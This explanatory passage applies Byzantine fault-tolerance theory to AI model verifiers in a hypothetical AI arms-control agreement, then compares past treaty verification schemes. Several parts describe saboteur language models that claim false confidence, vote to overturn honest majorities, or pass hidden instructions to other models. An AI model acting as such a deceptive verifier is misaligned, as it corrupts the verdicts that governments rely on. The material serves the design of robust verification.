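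The shape of the network still mattered. Jones and colleagues divided the 36 copies into nine tight clusters of four, with few links between clusters. In this network, copies of GPT-5.6-sol never agreed without messages, but they agreed in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could exchange them. States that talk mostly to their allies would form a network like this.

Jones and colleagues attribute the model's success partly to its readiness to give up its own preference and follow the majority of its neighbours. That helps when either colour will do, but it would be a defect in a verifier. If N's verifier finds a violation and then switches to "compliant" because most of the others said so, the group loses N's evidence. In He and Yu's terms, such conversation can reduce u while increasing e. The experiment also had no saboteurs, so it does not show how well GPT-5.6-sol would perform against B's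 verifier.

### Weighting, scoring and filtering answers

One way researchers have tried to limit the influence of a bad model is to give more weight to confident answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, measured confidence either by asking the model or by reading it from the model's internal activity. Each model adopted a neighbour's answer if the neighbour was more confident, and the group then picked the answer with the highest average confidence. When six of the seven models were "Byzantine", the version that used internal activity chose the right answer every time. The version that asked the model was right in 90 to 100% of rounds on school mathematics, but in only 20 to 40% on safety questions.

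Six bad models out of seven is far more than the 3f + 1 rule allows, but these six were weaker models rather than Byzantine ones in the usual sense. They did not try to deceive the others, and their low confidence made them identifiable. Zheng and colleagues tested the models on ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones tended to get them wrong.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, repeated the test with seven models, one of which gave poor answers and always claimed complete confidence. When every model was connected to every other, the accuracy of the four GPT-5 participants on common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17%. B's verifier could just as easily claim complete confidence. Reading confidence from the verifier's internal activity would not solve the problem for A, because B would supply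 the readings.

Lee and colleagues propose that each model score the others' answers for itself. It may discard up to a fixed number of answers that it scored below its own, lowest first, and it revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the GPT-5 participants in the same test went from 83% to 82%. When four copies of GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries on competition mathematics, their accuracy fell from 100% to 10% with confidence weighting and to 93% with the new method.

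This method works well on mathematics because a model that can solve a problem can often recognise a wrong solution. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong and overconfident model may discard the correct answers. They tested only one kind of attack. If B's false log misleads every honest verifier, each will score the false verdict highly and discard the true one.

Jo and Park's experiment used a system with no leader. Some models write answers, others score them on five criteria, and the system combines the scores using their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scorers' lists. A minority of extreme scores cannot move it far. The system answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, compared with an estimated 64 and 50 for two forms of voting on a leader's proposal. Jo and Park did not run those two protocols but assumed that they would accept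 an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking. In a separate test on one question, the system with eight honest scorers withstood six dishonest ones but not seven. Like the 2f + 1 rule, the geometric median protects against a dishonest minority but not against errors that the honest majority shares.

When the proposals are numbers, Anand and Pappas use an older and simpler filter. Before a model sees the others' proposals, a program removes the f highest and the f lowest. In one set of ten trials with fifteen honest models and two saboteurs, the filter raised the success rate from 10% to 100%. It even worked with more saboteurs than the theory allows, because they had been told to push towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas note that a saboteur could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest range. A and B could apply the filter to estimates of how much computing a cluster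 used, but not to verdicts of "compliant" or "violation", which have no highest or lowest values to remove.

### Models that only supply signed verdicts

In the conversations that Berdoz and colleagues studied, the models did two jobs at once. They formed a view and also tried to make everyone's views match. Ordinary software can do the second job reliably, so A and B could leave the models only the first:

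1. Software gives each model the same evidence and checks that the cryptographic fingerprints match.
2. Each model picks one verdict from a fixed list, without seeing the others' answers, and names the records it relied on.
3. Software signs the verdict and enters it in the common record through a conventional protocol such as PBFT.
4. Every participant applies the same counting rule to the same list of verdicts.

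The classical bounds then apply to recording and counting verdicts, because deterministic programs do both. If a model fails to reach a verdict, the group loses one vote, but the other verifiers can proceed. Each verifier could commit to its verdict before any verdict is revealed, to stop a late verifier from reacting to the others.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a system like this with ten models, up to two of them Byzantine, and certificates of five signatures. While auditing it, they found that two Byzantine models could overturn the honest majority. Eight honest models had split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence" over "support" for a claim. Both Byzantine models voted "support", which tied the vote at five each. The published tie-breaking rule favoured "support", so the system issued a valid certificate for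 the honest minority's view.

Requiring the winner to lead by at least one vote would have stopped this attack. The winner has to lead by more than f votes, here at least three, to guarantee that it is also the leading choice among the honest models. Under conditions strict enough for such a guarantee, the system reached a certified verdict on 72% of tasks when the liars voted without seeing the honest answers, and on 64% when they saw them first. A and B would need a procedure for the remaining cases. Even a guaranteed result would only reflect what the honest models believed.

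Xu and colleagues tried to certify the models' reasons as well as their verdicts, but proved that this makes the verdict no safer than a certified majority with an equally strong guarantee. Comparing the meaning of the models' explanations did not reliably expose false reasoning, because honest explanations varied so much in wording that distorted ones did not stand out. A tighter output format cut the variation among honest models about twentyfold, so A and B would do better to ask for a verdict, a list of records and a few fixed fields than for an essay.

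Keeping the models apart prevents discussion, which sometimes corrects mistakes. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, exchanging answers raised the weaker models' accuracy on mathematics from 42% to 55%. But discussion also lets B's verifier send text to A's, and Xu and colleagues cite research showing that instructions hidden in such text can spread from one model to another. A and B could have every model sign one verdict before any discussion and another afterwards, and keep both in the common record. If A's verifier changed its verdict from "violation" to "compliant" after a message from B's, both governments could read the message and judge whether it contained a good argument.

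## What if the participants are self-interested rather than faulty?

Every bound so far takes f, the number of faulty verifiers, as given. But a self-interested state cheats when it expects to gain from it, so f depends on the stakes. Either rival might also offer the neutral states enough to make them cheat too. f could be zero in most months and four in a month when the stakes are high.

Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, met this problem among students and co-workers whose computers store backups of one another's files. Everyone would like to have storage without providing any. A fixed limit on the number of deviating participants makes no sense, they argue, if all of them may gain by deviating. They sort participants into three classes, whose initials give the BAR model its name:

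- **Byzantine** participants may deviate in any way and for any reason. They include participants with goals that the designers don't know about, such as harming the system.
- **Altruistic** participants follow the protocol even when deviating would pay.
- **Rational** participants deviate if and only if it increases their net benefit, which the designers can work out from known costs and gains.

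A protocol must keep its guarantees for everyone outside the Byzantine class, and Aiyer and colleagues don't assume that any participants are altruists. Under their stricter standard, following the protocol exactly must be every rational participant's best choice. A looser standard lets rational participants take shortcuts, as long as no profitable shortcut breaks the guarantees.

To meet the stricter standard, designers first prove that the protocol works if every non-Byzantine participant follows it. They then show, message by message, that nobody gains by leaving a message out, changing it, sending it early or late, or adding another. If someone would gain, the designers change the protocol. In the backup system, for example, a participant could save bandwidth by falsely reporting a timeout instead of passing on a long command. Aiyer and colleagues made the timeout report as long as the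 longest possible command, so lying saves no bandwidth.

Another conflict of interest raised the number of participants needed to tolerate f Byzantine faults from 3f + 1 to 3f + 2. Suppose participant N is slow to add an entry to the common record on its turn. The others want to close the round with a blank entry so that their own turns come sooner, but N could obstruct the round to save its entry. Aiyer and colleagues therefore bar N from the steps that close the round. This requires one extra participant, so tolerating one Byzantine fault takes five participants instead of four.

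### Selfish participants and hostile ones

The BAR model assumes that rational participants want the service to work. Each values its backups far more than the resources it spends taking part, and accepts no added risk of losing them. Rational participants also act alone, since Aiyer and colleagues class any that collude as Byzantine. The 2017 paper *Building Regular Registers with Rational Malicious Servers and Anonymous Clients* contrasts these selfish participants with rational ones that benefit when the protocol fails.

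B is selfish in most months but hostile in a few. While B is complying, it wants correct verdicts because they also restrain A. If B has hidden a training run, it wants the verifiers to fail, and adjusting the effort of sending messages will not change that. The designers would then have to class B's verifier as Byzantine, along with any neutral verifier that B has bribed, so they would again have to guess f.

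Some models include the gain from sabotage in the calculation. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) cites a consensus protocol by Ranchal-Pedrosa and colleagues that tolerates k rational and t Byzantine participants if the total number of participants, n, is greater than both 3k/2 + 3t and 2(k + t). With two rational participants and no Byzantine ones, five participants in total are enough, compared with seven if those two are treated as Byzantine. But the result holds only if the rational participants gain no more from a disagreement than the designers estimated. On a blockchain, that gain is a sum of money someone could steal, whereas A and B have no agreed value for a lead in AI.

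### Could talk replace a trusted broker?

A and B could avoid many of these difficulties if they had a broker they both trusted, which game theorists call a mediator. A mediator receives a private message from each player and sends each one a result calculated from all the messages. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, note that a mediator makes Byzantine agreement trivial, because everyone can send it their input and adopt the majority value it returns.

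Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, asked when players can get the same outcome by exchanging messages among themselves. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because they commit nobody to anything. The outcome should survive both self-interest and malice, which led to three definitions:

- A set of strategies, one for each player, is **k-resilient** if no coalition of up to k players can do better by deviating together. With k = 1, this is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.
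- It is **t-immune** if no group of up to t players can make the others worse off, whatever the group does.
- It is **(k, t)-robust** if it is t-immune and also remains k-resilient whatever t other players do, even if they help the coalition.

Unlike the t players, the k players have known preferences. A player who seems malicious may just be pursuing a goal that nobody else understands.

The number of players needed to replace a mediator depends on what else is available to them. The table gives the thresholds from *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) for players whose messages always arrive on time. Rows marked "approximate" allow a small chance of failure or a small possible gain from deviating.

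| What the players have | Players required | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 2, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private lines between every pair | 3k + 3t + 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Private lines, known preferences and a punishment | 2k + 3t + 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| A channel that gives everyone the same message (approximate) | 2k + 2t + 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cryptography (approximate) | k + 3t + 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
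| Cryptography and a common list of public keys (approximate) | k + t + 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The top row is the 3f + 1 rule with f = k + t, so each self-interested player raises the number of players required by three, just as each malicious one does. Abraham and colleagues prove several of their lower bounds by constructing games that the players could win only by solving an impossible version of Byzantine agreement. Below each threshold, talk cannot replace the mediator in at least one game, though it may still work in others.

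Knowing the players' preferences makes it possible to threaten them. In this theory, a punishment is a set of actions that, if all the other players carry it out, leaves up to k + t deviating players worse off than if they had cooperated, whatever they do. In the second row, the threat of punishment reduces the number of players needed by k.

Without deadlines, the threshold in the top row can rise to 4k + 4t + 1, because nobody can tell a deserter from a slow player. In the 2018 paper, players can leave a will, with instructions for an executor to follow if the talks never end. If the will imposes a punishment, 3k + 4t + 1 players are enough. A and B could write such a clause into their agreement, for example one that automatically suspends certain benefits if a case stays open. But none of the paper's thresholds is low enough for two players.

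### What two players can do without a broker

Two self-interested players can approximately replace a mediator if they have reliable deadlines and cryptography. Suppose states A and B have agreed to limit their combined training compute. Each wants to know whether the total is under the limit without revealing its own figure. They can use cryptography to calculate the answer and split it into two pieces, one for each state, that are useless on their own. The states then have to swap pieces, and if one receives the other's piece without sending its own, only that state learns the answer.

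The 2006 paper solves this by adding dummy rounds. In each round, the pieces contain the real answer with probability α and otherwise contain nothing. Neither state can tell whether a round is real until it has both pieces. If one fails to send its piece, the other stops for good.

Suppose the answer is worth 1 to B if both states learn it, 10 if only B does, and 0 if neither does. By withholding its piece, B gets 10 with probability α and otherwise gets nothing, for an average of 10α. Cooperating gives B 1, so cheating doesn't pay as long as α is at most 1/10. In general, the condition for each player is

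α ≤ (value if both learn − value if neither learns) / (value if it alone learns − value if neither learns).

With α = 1/10, the exchange takes ten rounds on average. If learning the answer alone were worth 1,000, it would take a thousand rounds, which software could still handle easily. The 2007 paper proves that two players can't avoid this dependence on the stakes, even if they can punish each other. Without cryptography, two players in some games cannot replace a mediator even approximately.

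The scheme relies on each player preferring an answer to no answer, because its only punishment is to stop. If B has exceeded the limit, it would rather nobody learned the total, so stopping gives B what it wants. To deter B, A would need to threaten something B considers worse than revealing the total, such as withdrawing from the whole agreement.

B can also give false inputs. Abraham and colleagues warn in the 2006 paper that their method works only for calculations in which the players would tell a trusted mediator the truth. They cite a result by Shoham and Tennenholtz about players who want to know whether the sum of their private bits is odd or even. A player can lie about its bit, which gives everyone else the wrong answer, and then correct the answer for itself. If B reports half its actual compute, the total will be under the limit whether a broker or a protocol calculates it.

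A mediator in this theory knows only what the players tell it. Cryptography can largely replace a mediator that combines A's and B's secret figures, chooses a random site to inspect or releases two documents at the same moment. These theorems don't apply to a mediator that sends inspectors or judges whether B's log is genuine.

Abraham and colleagues also argue that companies wouldn't simply hire an auditing firm, because alliances on the internet change too quickly for every new group to find someone it trusts. They acknowledge that their method moves trust from the mediator to the communication lines and, for the smallest groups, to the list of public keys. Two states that expect to monitor each other for years have more time to look for a mediator, though they may find it easier to agree on a list of keys.

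### Liars and silent participants need different defences

A Byzantine participant can attack agreement, by telling different participants different things, or termination, by going silent. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, point out that participants with different motives may do only one of these. On a blockchain, a participant might cause a disagreement to steal money, but it loses its rewards if it goes offline. They therefore count three kinds of fault separately:

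- **t** is the number of Byzantine participants, which may do anything.
- **d** is the number of deceitful participants, which send conflicting messages but otherwise follow the protocol.
- **q** is the number of benign ones, which may crash, send useless messages or stay silent, but never send conflicting messages that could cause a disagreement.

It has been proved that consensus under partial synchrony is possible if and only if n > 3t + d + 2q. With only Byzantine faults, this reduces to n > 3t, the usual 3f + 1 rule.

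Four verifiers can tolerate one Byzantine fault, since 4 > 3. By this formula, they can instead tolerate one deceitful verifier and one silent one together, since 4 > 1 + 2. Suppose N is offline and B's verifier sends A's verifier a signed "violation" and M a signed "compliant". A decision initially needs three signatures, but only A's verifier and M are behaving correctly. In Basilic, they compare the signed messages and find that B's verifier has signed contradictory ones. They remove it from the group, which lowers the number of signatures required from three to two, so A's verifier and M can finish without N.

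This works only if B's verifier keeps to one kind of misbehaviour. If it could both send conflicting messages and go silent, it would count as Byzantine, and the group would need more than 3 + 2 = 5 members, or at least six.

The number of signatures required, h, determines which kind of fault the group handles best. Agreement requires h > (n + d + t)/2, while termination requires h ≤ n − q − t. Seven verifiers that require six signatures can tolerate four deceitful members and one silent one. If they require only four signatures, they can tolerate three silent members but no deceitful ones.

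Rival states probably have the opposite incentives to blockchain participants. B gains little by convincing A of one verdict and N of another, because the contradiction will come out and discredit B. B may gain a lot by preventing any verdict. Tolerating silence also requires more verifiers than tolerating deceit, because each silent verifier adds two to the formula, compared with one for each deceitful verifier. A and B should therefore be cautious about choosing a smaller group based on this result.

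### Proving who broke an agreement

If too many verifiers cheat, the group may reach two conflicting decisions, but the signatures can then show who was responsible. A protocol is accountable if it guarantees this. *Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) presented the first accountable Byzantine consensus algorithm. The algorithm reaches consensus if fewer than a third of participants are malicious. If more are malicious and cause a disagreement, it eventually identifies at least a third of the group as culprits.

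With four verifiers, a decision requires three signatures, so any two decisions share at least two signers. Suppose A's verifier holds a "violation" decision signed by itself, N and M, while B's verifier holds a "compliant" decision from the same round signed by itself, N and M. A correct verifier never signs conflicting decisions in the same round, so anyone with both sets of signatures can identify N and M as the culprits, without knowing when any message arrived or trusting the person who supplied the records.

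With 3f + 1 participants, the overlap has at least f + 1 members. The protocol is designed to tolerate at most f faults, so identifying all these members as faulty shows that the assumed limit was exceeded.

Culprits can also avoid signing two verdicts in the same round. N and M might help A's verifier close the case as a violation, then tell the next primary that they had prepared nothing. The new primary could propose "compliant", and N and M could sign that too. Correct verifiers sometimes change their votes between rounds, so the two votes alone don't prove misconduct. The proof must pair N's and M's original signatures with their false reports to the new primary, so someone must have kept those reports. Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli's *Brief Announcement* (2020) likewise warns that detecting equivocation is not enough and that participants need additional logs.

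*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that small details determine whether such evidence exists. If PBFT's participants sign every message, the records of one honest participant are enough to convict f + 1 culprits, provided that no more than 2f participants are faulty. Another version of PBFT replaces some signatures with codes based on a key that only the sender and recipient share. It is just as secure against f faults, but after a disagreement, even the records of every honest participant may not be enough to convict anyone. An outsider can't rely on such a code because the recipient could have produced it too.

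Smaller groups also leave less evidence. Sheng and colleagues prove that if a protocol relies on deadlines to work with 2f + 1 participants, it cannot guarantee proof of more than one culprit's guilt. If A and B used deadlines to reduce a group of seven to five, either group would tolerate two faults, but after a disagreement the group of seven could convict three culprits and the group of five could convict at most one.

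*Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method for adding accountability to existing protocols, so designers no longer need to build a new one to get it.

In the example with four verifiers, the proof incriminates N and M, although A or B may have bribed them. It shows that someone used N's key to sign both decisions, but not who paid for this or whether a thief had copied the key.

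### Misconduct that leaves no proof

Aiyer and colleagues compare two contradictory signed messages to a signed confession. They call silence a case of "he said/she said", because a third party cannot tell whether B's verifier ignored A's request or A never sent one. Delay leaves no proof either, because B's verifier can always claim that a message reached it too late.

Under the protocol, participants can retaliate against silence without proof. If A's verifier is expecting a message from B's, it ignores everything else from B's verifier until that message arrives. A participant that sends a message late must do a "penance", an extra task whose burden slightly outweighs what it could expect to gain by being late. Network faults will force some honest participants to do penance, so the penalty must be small. A and B might adopt a similar rule in which every missed deadline entitles the other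 side to one more site visit. An honest state would lose little from the extra visits, but they would make silence less attractive to a state with something to hide.

Silence can also be proved if requests go through the group. In the backup system, A's verifier would submit its question to the common record instead of sending it directly to B's verifier, and B's verifier would have to reply in the same record. If no reply appeared in time, a quorum could sign a statement saying so. This would stop A from inventing a request and B from denying that it received one. The statement would not show whether B had a power cut, and B could still dispute it if its line to the group had failed.

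A false but consistent verdict is harder to deal with. If B's verifier tells everyone "compliant", it hasn't contradicted itself. Even if all four verifiers sign the same false verdict, there is only one decision, so there is no overlap to examine. A later discovery, such as a photograph of a hidden data centre, might prove the verdict wrong, but it wouldn't show whether the verifiers lied or made the kind of honest mistake that He and Yu describe.

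### Are states like blockchain participants with deposits?

Many blockchains require participants to put down a deposit. If someone submits proof that a participant signed conflicting messages, the protocol confiscates some or all of the deposit, a penalty known as slashing. States have no such deposit under an AI agreement, but they can lose their reputation, the other side's cooperation or the agreement itself.

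The case for treating the loss of a deposit and the loss of an agreement that restrains a rival as equivalent is that deterrence depends on the size of the loss, not its form. If a participant would gain G by cheating, expects to be caught with probability p, and would lose L if caught, then cheating is not worthwhile as long as p × L is greater than G. Aiyer and colleagues allow for penalties outside the protocol, including fines and social disgrace, and note that participants take long-term consequences more seriously when they have lasting identities. An anonymous blockchain user who loses a deposit can return under another name, but B cannot.

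States can also make credible threats without a deposit. Under the 2007 definition, a punishment must hurt the offender but may also hurt the punishers, so they might not carry it out. According to Abraham and colleagues, Ben-Porath had earlier required the punishment itself to be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by abandoning it alone. An unrestricted AI race could meet this condition. A's threat to withdraw would then be credible, because once B had cheated and A had resumed racing, neither would want to slow down alone, even though both had preferred the agreement.

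One objection is that L may be too small. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli list blockchain attacks that caused losses of between $70,000 and $18 million, which a deposit can exceed. But a state that expected a decisive military advantage from a hidden training run might accept any loss of reputation. It would also want to cheat most when it was about to leave the agreement anyway, and the threat of ending cooperation would then do little to deter it.

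Slashing is also automatic, whereas A would have to decide to punish B, and doing so would harm A too. If A withdrew, it would lose access to B's data centres, so it might prefer to overlook a minor offence, and B could plan on that. A blockchain with thousands of participants can expel one and continue, but an agreement between two states would end if either were expelled. The states could place money with a third party to make the penalty automatic, but they would then need to trust that party.

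The more serious difference is in p. On a blockchain, the protocol's own messages usually reveal the offence, because spending the same money twice requires participants to sign conflicting records. Those records prove both the cheating and the harm. B's offence would be training a forbidden model, which it can do without its verifier sending conflicting messages. Signatures alone would have no chance of convicting B of that offence, so p × L would be zero however large the deposit. Slashing and its diplomatic substitutes can deter B from giving A and N different verdicts, but deterring it from hiding the training run requires evidence from outside the protocol.

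## How have treaties combined the findings of several states?

Arms-control agreements can be compared by who gathers the evidence about rival states, who holds it and who judges it. Consensus theory also considers how many participants can lie or go silent before the arrangement fails, a question negotiators rarely asked.

In the simplest arrangement, each state collects its own evidence and reaches its own verdict. As Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. In 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side checked with its own satellites and sensors. Their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences relied on the same means, though each agreement also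 set up a body where the two sides could discuss compliance.

The later Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty added on-site inspections but still left disputes to a commission in which neither side could outvote the other, as under the "both" rule for two verifiers. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and the commission could not resolve the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that states should use such commissions early and in confidence, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public.

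### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates collecting data from judging whether a state has broken the treaty. Under the treaty text published by its organisation, CTBTO (2023), host states own and operate the monitoring stations, so an accused state may produce some of the evidence about itself. The planned network has 170 seismic stations, 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that detect low-frequency sound and 11 that monitor the oceans. They send their data to an International Data Centre, which must give every member equal access to all of it, raw and processed.

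The Data Centre also scores each event against standard criteria and screens out those that appear to be earthquakes or to have other non-nuclear causes. But final judgements about the nature of an event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". A member can ask the Centre to apply the member's own criteria or install the member's software. A and B could therefore run their own verifiers there on the same record and reach opposite verdicts.

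Any member can request an inspection, and an Executive Council of 51 states has 96 hours to vote on it. Approval takes 30 votes. Once inspectors have sent their first report, which is due within 25 days, the inspection continues unless 26 Council members vote to stop it. An absent Council member therefore counts against starting an inspection but in favour of continuing one.

The inspection team may not include nationals of the accuser or the accused. A member can reject individual inspectors only before it receives notice of an inspection. Inspectors who disagree may attach their differing observations to the report. The Council then considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. A state that makes a frivolous request may have to pay for the preparations and may temporarily lose the right to request inspections. A and B could add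 a similar penalty to the "either" rule, which otherwise lets one dishonest verifier accuse the other side without consequence.

Most other substantive decisions of the Council require votes from two thirds of its members, or 34. Any two groups of 34 share at least 17 members, which would be just enough to prevent conflicting decisions if 16 members were Byzantine, the most that a group of 51 can tolerate. This is a coincidence, since the treaty contains no estimate of how many members might act dishonestly. Members also vote in their governments' interests, so a bloc of 18 could block a finding of non-compliance without breaking any rule.

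These collective powers do not yet exist. The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications were still missing in February 2026. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, 2026) put total ratifications at 179 in September, but *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) lists the United States, Russia and China among the nuclear-armed states that refuse to ratify. The monitoring network operates anyway, so members have had a common record for years but cannot order an inspection.

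### One alleged test and several verdicts

On 6 February 2026, a US official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new US tests, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. On the day of the accusation, CTBTO (2026) stated that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020.

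Eleven days later, CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the data alone could not establish their cause. According to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), the recording came from a network station in Kazakhstan.

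Outside experts did not settle the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal whose pattern could fit an explosion. It cautioned that earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when only one high-quality station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a search of several geological databases found no seismic event at the test site. Those databases evidently lacked the faint signals that the treaty network had recorded, which shows why it matters that all parties start from the same data.

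The US official also alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This can make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a US National Academies report cited by Liang. A 300-tonne test would then resemble one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. A weak signal therefore cannot show whether China conducted a test, because it could come from a muffled explosion or from a small earthquake, which is a common event. An on-site inspection might have produced better evidence, but no member can request one until the treaty takes effect.

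A and B could end up in the same position if they shared an ambiguous recording of a chip's power supply.

### Several laboratories for one chemical sample

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the same physical evidence to more than one laboratory. According to its sampling guidance, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. The inspected state receives one as a reference, the inspectors use two on site, and they set aside the other five. If the case requires off-site analysis, at least two independent laboratories must carry it out.

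In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 member states (OPCW, 2026). The Director-General chooses among them. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests to stay on the list. One that fails can no longer receive real samples, though it may do other work for the organisation.

If one of two laboratories is wrong, comparing their results can reveal the error but not which laboratory made it. Honest laboratories might also disagree if one has an instrument that detects smaller traces. The convention's sampling rules contain no formula for settling such a difference, and the secretariat compiles the results for its inspection report. The spare portions would allow more tests. If five laboratories each analysed one portion, a secretariat that both sides trusted could rely on the majority result even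 if two were false.

The proficiency tests resemble He and Yu's proposal to measure shared errors on cases with known answers. They reveal incompetence better than dishonesty, because a laboratory could pass every test and still lie about a real sample. Additional laboratories also cannot correct a mistake made when the sample was collected. If B steered inspectors away from the contaminated part of a building, every laboratory would correctly report a clean sample.

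The laboratories report on chemistry, and the member states judge compliance. In April 2021, the states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights over its use of chemical weapons, despite Russia's opposition. A majority thus reached a verdict that a powerful member rejected.

### Five votes out of eight on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also allowed a majority to overrule the inspected state, but only on access to suspected sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collected the evidence. If it asked to visit an undeclared site and could not settle the matter with Iran within 14 days, a Joint Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran had three more days to carry it out. Alterman, writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes this 24-day process as "managed access".

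The commission consisted of Iran, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU's foreign policy chief. *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave each member one vote. Five votes were enough to settle an access dispute, and there was no minimum attendance. Most other decisions required consensus, so Iran could block them.

Any two groups of five share at least 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 members. If one member voted both ways, the other shared member would still prevent two conflicting decisions. If two did so, both decisions could pass. A Byzantine protocol for eight participants can tolerate two such members, but needs six matching votes. Requiring only five votes let the commission decide with three members absent.

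Voting both ways was never a realistic danger, because any member could demand a recorded vote that all the others would see. It mattered more which members could supply the five votes needed for a decision on access. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the EU could do so over the objections of Iran, Russia and China, but only if all five agreed. Any other group of five had to include at least one of the three objectors. Together, those three could block a decision by winning over one Western member, but they needed two Western votes to pass one of their own.

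If the members always voted as two blocs, the commission effectively had two participants, and neither could serve as a neutral check on the other. The voting threshold then only determined in advance which bloc would win. Even a successful vote did not establish that Iran had cheated, and Iran still controlled physical access to the site.

When a state wanted to sell Iran nuclear-related goods, a working group under the deal recommended approval if no member had objected after 30 working days. In an access dispute, by contrast, a member that stayed silent was effectively voting no.

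The United States withdrew in 2018, as the encyclopedia entry *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records. Winning an access dispute still required five votes, but the remaining Western members had only four, so they now needed the support of Iran, Russia or China. In 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted.

### Choosing among identical measuring devices

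In warhead inspection, as with other arms-control equipment, the host must certify that a measuring device will not leak secrets, and the monitor must authenticate its readings. Either side can veto the device, so a vote cannot settle whether to use it.

Each check is fairly simple by itself, but both states want to be the last to handle the device. If the monitor had it last, it could add a hidden transmitter. If the host had it last, it could make the device accept a dummy as a real warhead. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure that gives neither state this advantage:

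1. The two states design the device together. Neither may supply a sealed component or use a secret key.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The monitor randomly picks one copy for the inspection and at least one other to take home.
4. The monitor examines the copies it took home in any way it likes, while the rest stay under joint seal as spares.
5. Both states test the selected copy together and then use it.

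The copy that goes home has never measured a warhead, so the host can safely let the monitor take it apart. The host cannot know in advance which copy the monitor will use. If there are ten copies and the monitor takes one home, the host does best by rigging five. The chance that the monitor then uses a rigged copy and examines an honest one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the monitor takes four home, the host does best by rigging two, and the host's chance of success falls to about 11%.

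These figures assume that the monitor would recognise a rigged copy and that nobody can swap a copy after selection. MacArthur and colleagues warn that tracking every copy is the hard part, and that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive. They describe joint development as only partially tested.

The procedure needs no voting rule because there is only one reading. The states have to agree on the device before they know what it will show, so neither can tell whether a strict design will help or hurt its case. A state can still prevent an inspection by rejecting every design, much as either state can refuse to sign a reading in Simmons's scheme for shared sensors.

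### Shared ledgers for nuclear material

Finland's nuclear regulator has tried software closer to a consensus protocol. *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* describes SLAFKA, a prototype ledger that the regulator developed with the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a US research institute. According to the Stimson Center, the partners modeled it on Finland's central database of nuclear material and launched it in March 2020.

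Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA* explains that a facility using the ledger sees only the material it holds or is about to receive, while the regulator sees every transaction. Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Tutorial* demonstrates three kinds of entry. One facility records a shipment, another records its receipt, and the regulator marks the material as verified after physically inspecting it. Only the regulator can make the third kind of entry, so one participant alone decides whether material is verified.

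SLAFKA uses Hyperledger Fabric, a common framework for ledgers with restricted membership. Fabric's "endorsement policies" specify which users must approve a transaction (Stanley Center, 2019). A and B could use such a policy to require that both states approve every entry. A separate ordering service then puts the approved entries in sequence.

The ordering services in Fabric's standard releases at the time could tolerate crashes but not Byzantine faults, so SLAFKA probably had the same limitation. Fabric added a Byzantine fault-tolerant ordering service in 2024. Crash tolerance may be enough for a national regulator that runs or supervises all the computers, but not for A and B, because a dishonest ordering service could show each of them a different history.

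### One joint device or several national verifiers?

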